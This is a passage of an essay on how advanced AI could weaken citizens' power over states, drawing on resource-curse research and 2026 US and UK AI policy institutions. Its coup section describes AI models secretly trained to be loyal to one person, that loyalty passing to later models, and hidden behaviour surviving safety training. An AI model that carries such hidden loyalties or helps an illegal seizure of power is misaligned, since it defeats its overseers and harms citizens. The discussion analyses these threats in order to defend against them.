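
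Culture, meaning beliefs and customs as well as art and media, could make this harder to resist. In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers and test thousands of versions of a message to find the most persuasive. A government could regulate what AI systems tell people, but it would then control much of what voters learned about the government.

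The economy adds to the pressure on both. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If this weakens the rules, their profits grow, and they can spend more on lobbying.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could become permanently powerless. In the milder scenario, most people are well off but no longer decide what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worst scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

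The argument gives reasons why each loss could cause another, but no estimate of how strong these effects are. These effects can also work in people's favour. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes and restricted their sale, and smoking fell from about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. But that took decades, and most of the doctors, judges and voters behind the change did not depend on tobacco companies for advice or income. People resisting AI companies might depend on them for both.

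### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more narrowly on where governments get their money. A government that taxes its people earns more when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. It has less reason to invest in them if its income comes from oil or minerals, and researchers call the harm that often follows the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, because a few companies and states would earn most of the income and would gain little by spending it on people.

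Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, explain such differences largely by what rulers fear. Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state to keep people loyal. Drago and Laine doubt that a dictator with advanced AI would have the same fear, since surveillance could find rebels early and autonomous drones could defeat them.

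Norway is the hopeful case because it remains one of the world's most democratic countries despite having an oil fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But it was already a stable democracy with honest and capable officials when it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at about 30 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway also still needs people to staff its courts and police. Many rich democracies would enter the transition with institutions like Norway's, but they might come to depend on AI far more than Norway ever has on oil.

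### Whether oil really makes governments worse

Researchers dispute the resource curse, but Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil tends to keep autocracies in power, increases some kinds of corruption and helps start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully moved to democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

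Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of this research compared different countries over fairly short periods. The oil states, many of which are in the Middle East and North Africa, could have stayed autocratic for other reasons, such as their earlier history. When Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, they found no resource curse.

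Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found each side partly right. They compared countries that had at least $100 of oil income per person with all the others. From 1940 to 1980, both groups became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below the $100 line became democratic more than twice as often as those above it. With the line at $500, the countries below it became democratic five times as often.

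Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poor countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource strengthens rulers only when the rulers get the income. A large public stake in AI companies could then create the danger Drago and Laine describe, unless the law sends that income directly to citizens.

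Later research has not settled the matter. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no reliable long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse when they left earlier democratic institutions out of the analysis, which suggests that those institutions explain part of the pattern. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, Guyana's recent, very large oil discovery has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, doubts that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing, as the economic version of the theory holds.

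The research is least conclusive on whether oil can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which is the question that matters most to today's democracies. Some of the studies that Ross reviews found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no effect, and a few found that it helped rich democracies and damaged poor ones. By contrast, all seven local studies that he describes, from countries including Brazil, India and the United States, found that windfalls helped politicians stay in office longer. That is a much smaller harm than the end of democracy, though in Brazil windfalls also brought less educated candidates and more corruption.

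The political scientist Laura Paler tested the link between taxes and accountability more directly in an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored officials more when the experiment presented public money as their taxes than when it presented the money as a windfall. A visible tax on consumption might therefore preserve some of this monitoring after wages have shrunk.

The comparison with oil is also too mild in some ways. An oil state still needs soldiers and clerks, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. Of 36 oil producers whose output fell for at least ten years, 33 had become more democratic a decade after the peak. AI income need never decline, so this route to democracy may not exist.

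### Seizing a state run by machines

Someone could also take power from citizens deliberately. Seizing a state illegally has required many helpers, and Yoon's helpers were too reluctant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove the need for so many human helpers.

A president could openly equip the army and civil service with AI systems that follow the president's orders even when those orders are illegal. Each purchase might look like a sensible way to ensure discipline. Once these systems had replaced enough soldiers and officials, the people who remained could no longer block an illegal order by refusing to carry it out.

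A coup could also start inside an AI lab. Someone with access to the training process could make a model secretly loyal to them. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually buy weapons that secretly obeyed that person.

Or a few executives or officials might have sole access to the most capable model. They could set a vast number of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons, while everyone who might stop them relied on weaker systems.

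Replacing an army with machines would take years and large public budgets, so a functioning legislature would have time to notice whom the machines obeyed. Loyalties hidden in the AI are harder to rule out. Researchers led by Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training, although nobody has shown that a loyalty can survive several generations of models and then be used in a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful abilities.

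### Why citizens might keep their hold

Voters and courts have power that doesn't come from citizens' work. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Officials obey a court partly because they expect other officials to obey it, and this expectation can survive a change in who pays the taxes. Voters could also use their current power to write protections into law before their work loses its value.

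This is a serious reply, and Norway's experience supports it. Pensioners are a weaker example than they seem, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Obeying the law is also a human habit. Machines that enforce the law will obey it only if someone has designed them to, so control over their design becomes as important as the constitution.

AI could also help citizens watch the government. Someone who lost a disability benefit could have an AI adviser check the decision against the law and write an appeal, which few claimants can pay a lawyer to do. An opposition party with a tiny staff could examine the whole national budget. The state could also use AI to deliver better services and catch more corruption. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that would argue for people's interests in dealings too fast or complicated for them to follow. But if the company that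 supplied a person's adviser also ran the benefits office, that person might not know whose interests the adviser served.

Owners of capital have their own reasons to want limits on the state, since a data centre is worth little to its owner if a ruler can confiscate it. They need courts and someone to enforce the courts' judgments. These limits would also help ordinary citizens if they owned shares, or if courts applied the same rules to everyone. They would do much less for people with no property, since a state can protect owners and neglect everyone else. The owners might not be safe either. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

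AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, and do so more reliably than people. If coup plotters ordered 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd and one in a hundred refused, they would still have about 9,900 willing soldiers. If they used 10,000 copies of one AI model instead, the copies would probably all behave alike. They would all refuse if the model had been trained well, but a flaw or a hidden loyalty in the model could give the plotters all 10,000.

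Governments may not want to buy such a model. A US appeals court has accepted Claude's refusals of some government tasks as part of the case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Someone also has to decide which orders are unlawful. A model that left this to the president would offer no protection when the president gave the unlawful orders, and one that relied on its developer's view would give a private company a veto over the army. A model could instead follow court rulings, but a coup might be over before a court ruled.

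Even perfect obedience to the law would not fully resolve Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because people can lose influence through lawful decisions that each seem reasonable. Most of these replies show how people could avoid the bad outcomes, but not that they will. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as unlikely but very damaging, while Drago and Laine consider something close to it the default. They do not think it is inevitable, however, and want developers to build AI that assists people and that individuals can control.

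### A state too weak to govern

These dangers mostly assume that the state controls powerful AI. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier also consider the opposite case in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance or by making companies and other private groups so capable that the state loses its authority.

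A state could lose authority if people found private AI services more convenient than its own. If its courts took two years to settle a dispute, businesses might prefer a private AI arbitrator that took two minutes. If the company running the arbitrator also provided its customers' security and income, those customers would have little reason to pay taxes or obey the state. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, fears this kind of future, in which power passes to the owners of AI infrastructure.

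Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that systems that already screen job applicants and decide on loans exercise power that no individual fully directs, though they don't claim that these systems are persons. For now, a bank owns the system that refuses a loan, and a regulator can fine the bank. Describing the system as a separate actor would fit better if the regulator needed the same system to work out what the bank had done.

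### Four possible outcomes and how to recognise them

Imagine a country where a data centre uses so much water that a town's wells are running dry, and most voters want it closed.

A strong government is decisive whether or not it answers to its citizens, but they have power only if it does. If it is answerable, voters elect a party that promises to close the data centre, and that party closes it. An unanswerable government could also close it, but ignores the voters because it doesn't need them.

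In a hollow state, voters elect a new government and its minister signs an order, but nothing changes. The ministry depends on AI systems to assess what is possible, draft its rules and carry them out, and officials can't make the systems do anything else. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes such a state, in which people still vote and pass budgets after the important decisions have moved elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards, but the model is too abstract to support a forecast.

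In a replaced state, nobody consults the minister, because a company or a group of AI systems supplies the town's water, settles its disputes and controls the machines that could use force.

| Test | Strong and answerable | Strong and unanswerable | Hollow | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruling party loses an election | It leaves and policy changes | It stays, or makes sure it can't lose | It leaves but policy stays the same | The result hardly matters to anyone |
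| A court rules against the government | Officials comply | Officials ignore the ruling or remove the judge | Officials accept the ruling but can't carry it out | People take their disputes elsewhere |
| The government orders its main AI supplier to stop a service | The supplier stops | The supplier stops | Officials back down because their own offices would stop working | The supplier ignores the order |
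| Someone wants to use force against citizens | Several independent people can refuse | A few leaders decide | Officials approve what the system recommends | A private owner or an AI system decides |

Economic figures are less useful for telling these outcomes apart. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching whether a state's revenue starts to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Such a shift would show that the state depended less on its people, but those two countries have opposite kinds of government. Stiefenhofer proposes an index of power equal to the share of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. In a country where that share was 60 per cent, an elected government might tax the income and spend it as voters wished, or a dictator might keep it.

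Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct political measures, such as how complicated laws have become, how much AI the courts and security forces use, and how much elections still change what governments do. A rise in the first two would be a warning. The effect of elections is the better test of who holds power, but it is harder to measure because a new government may keep an old policy for good reasons.

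The signs could also appear late. Ross found that a high level of oil wealth helps autocrats over many years, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. A country might depend on AI for revenue for a decade before its leaders discovered how little they needed the public. Governments could look for some weaknesses earlier. For example, a tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week to see whether its staff could still collect taxes and explain the decisions they had been signing.

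## Whether government experience gained now keeps its value

Suppose a lawyer joins the Commerce Department's export bureau in 2027 to learn how chip licensing works, and hopes to be useful in an AI crisis in 2032. Those five years of experience will be of little use in the crisis unless three conditions hold. Governments must still be decisive. The export bureau must have a say in the crisis, which it won't if the president settles the matter by treaty or if the dangerous models need few chips. And the lawyer must offer something that officials can't get more cheaply from an AI system.

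Faster progress in AI could make governments stronger but most of their present inspectors unnecessary, because a government with very capable AI could check every chip shipment and read every lab's reports. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that capable bureaucracies will matter more than ever as AI makes societies more complex and disrupts economies. That may well be right, but a capable bureaucracy in 2032 might employ far fewer people than one does today.

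### The offices that acted in 2026

BIS, the export bureau, had the largest direct effect on AI companies in 2026, but it is small for its job. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term staffing plan. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes an agency of about 500 people that had lost a series of longtime officials by January 2026. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the departing officials included Matt Borman, the bureau's expert on rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, and that the bureau was short of licensing officers.

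Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the average licence application to the Bureau of Industry and Security took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts staff turnover at nearly 20 per cent. In June 2025 the bureau had only 12 officers abroad to check on foreign buyers. Its head asked Congress for money to raise that number to 30, and for $6 million to spend on engineers and other technical experts, according to Axios (2025).

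The bureau's powers mattered a great deal in 2026, but the judgement of most of its staff apparently mattered much less, even though this shortage ought to make an experienced licensing officer valuable. Warren cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, delayed applications by reviewing the documents himself. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the bureau's November rule on rented computing power.

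CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing models, had plenty of expertise and almost no power. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, but no lab or agency has to follow the centre's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the recall, and that its results had little influence. The people who fought over the decision included David Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

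Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan to spend over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, agreed in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources". Pay is another obstacle. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and expects CAISI to need special authority to pay senior researchers more.

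CAISI also lost two directors between April and July. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports only that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, although a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary.

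In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Republican senator Ted Budd objected in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna objected in a letter (2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That could bring the staff closer to decision-makers, or make it harder for them to give unwelcome advice.

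Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no more legal power than CAISI, but its government listens to it more. AISI has about 200 staff, according to an advertisement for one of its directors. Transformer says that is more than three times as many as CAISI has, so CAISI probably has fewer than 70. AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million that CAISI gets from Congress. AISI's researchers can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable include several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered.

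At the end of November, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said he wanted an international agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). But AISI's influence with the prime minister doesn't guarantee it access to models, which it depends on companies to lend. In September the White House asked the labs to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, which left AISI without early access for 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second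 Act*).

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael made the decisions, and the department's contracting staff had to accept them. An official who knew procurement law could have warned Hegseth and Michael about the legal mistakes that later hurt the government's case before Judge Lin. Federal judges keep their posts for life, so a president can't dismiss one over a ruling. Few judges are experts on AI, though, so lawyers who can explain how the technology works will have influence for as long as officials obey courts.

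### What an official takes from the job

Government experience consists of several things, and they would lose their value in different circumstances.

| | The state acts through its normal institutions | A few officials decide | Companies and AI systems outpace the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of procedure | Very useful, since courts and other agencies can block a badly made order | Useful if the few ask for it | Useful mainly to companies that still deal with governments |
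| Legal authority | Stays with the post | Moves up to the few | Means little once nobody obeys |
| Security clearance | Opens most national security work | Necessary, but doesn't get its holder a hearing | Gives access to state secrets, while the labs hold the important ones |
| Personal trust | Helps | Matters most | Keeps some value if lab leaders share it |
| Technical judgement | Valuable while people do it better than AI | Valuable in someone the few already trust | Most useful inside a lab |

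Officials lose their legal authority when they leave their posts. A licensing officer who resigns can no longer approve shipments, and keeps only an understanding of how that authority works.

Clearances became more useful in 2026 because American AI policy moved towards the intelligence services. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI work and a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he was also due to run the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta (2026), *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). People without a clearance can take little part in work that Clayton's agencies keep secret. But when one person holds three such jobs, thousands of people with clearances compete for his time.

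Trust depends heavily on who is in power. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She kept her influence after Burnham took office in July, and in September his government made her AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burns had also worked at frontier labs, and that background seems to be why he lost his job in Washington.

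Companies value government experience too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the head of Parliament's science committee called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's move would fit a shift of power from governments to labs, but companies also hire lobbyists because governments have power over them.

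AI could make some of these skills less valuable even if there is no change in who holds power. Knowledge of procedure is the most likely to lose value, because most of it is in statutes, regulations and old decisions that an AI system can search in seconds. Unwritten knowledge, such as which committee chair will block a bill and why, should last longer. Technical judgement may shift from testing models to deciding whether to believe an AI system's test of another AI system. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in already had to make such decisions about their own AI tools. Trust could keep its value longer than procedural knowledge or technical judgement, because a minister who can't check an AI system's advice may want a person to vouch for it and take the blame if it is wrong.

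### Advice for people who expect little time

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends government work because carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. Someone has to draft a rule that holds up and get other agencies to accept it. Politicians have little time to study AI, so they rely on people they trust, and the guide argues that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference. But it advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Someone who joined at the bottom in 2027 might still be waiting for promotion when the transition ended.

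80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) advises readers to prepare for policy windows, short periods when leaders are paying attention to a subject and rules can change quickly. Nobody can predict when a window will open, so the piece recommends building expertise and contacts beforehand, staying flexible, and avoiding long qualifications such as PhDs, especially for people who expect the main decisions within a few years. This advice suits AI better than most fields because so many AI policy questions are new. When officials and companies began working out how to rate jailbreaks, or how much computing power a Chinese customer may rent, nobody had ten years' experience of either, so a capable newcomer could catch up within a year or so.

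Being ready helps only if the people who decide ask for advice, so the recall of Fable counts somewhat against this recommendation. When the opportunity to influence policy came, experts inside the government already had test results, but a few people close to the president made the decision without giving those results much weight.

But they needed help afterwards, because somebody had to write rules for the next model. At the end of June nobody, not even the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Appointees who have just claimed a new power and don't know how to use it may accept a workable draft from a fairly junior official.

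Political dismissals are harder to plan for. Appointees shape policy more than civil servants do, but they lose their jobs when the presidency changes hands, and sometimes after only four days. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* warns that some jobs, and even donations to candidates, can tie a person to one party. The value of that person's preparation for a crisis in 2032 would then depend partly on who wins an election. Career posts have also become less secure. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* (2025), a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked whether to stay in government, given the new administration's cuts.

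State governments avoid some of these problems. The 80,000 Hours guide says state jobs are easier to get and states make decisions much faster. California, for example, sued OpenAI before Congress had passed any law on runaway agents. The guide also warns that federal law could override what the states do.

### Rules that outlast the people who wrote them

Government experience can be useful well before 2032. An official who learns in 2027 how labs describe their near misses might recognise a dangerous one in 2028, and that benefit remains even if companies outpace the state in 2035 or AI systems replace the whole office. Work done during the transition could also affect what follows, for example by determining whether an army buys AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

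Early staff may have unusual influence because other people build on what they write. Judges still apply Justice Jackson's test from the steel case more than 70 years later. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. McBride describes how many developing countries similarly adopted Indian technology for digital government. IFP expects tests for dangerous abilities to keep running for many years once built, though this looks optimistic because labs improve their models so quickly.

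Other early work didn't last. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within months of its publication, and BIS's long-standing advice on remote use of software did not stop the recall of Fable. CAISI's testing programme has continued through a change of president and two changes of name, but the administration stopped publishing the results in a single month.

Inspect has spread because people outside the British government have their own reasons to use it, and they could keep their copies if ministers lost interest, whereas a regulation lasts only until someone with the power to repeal it does so. The early staff most likely to have lasting influence may therefore be those who write things that others adopt, such as a test, a technical standard or a contract term that allies copy. If a contracting official in 2027 required outside experts to check military AI for hidden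 loyalties, and other armies did the same, the requirement could still protect people when no contracting officials were left. If the next defence secretary deleted it before anyone else had copied it, it would have achieved little, like the AI Diffusion Rule.
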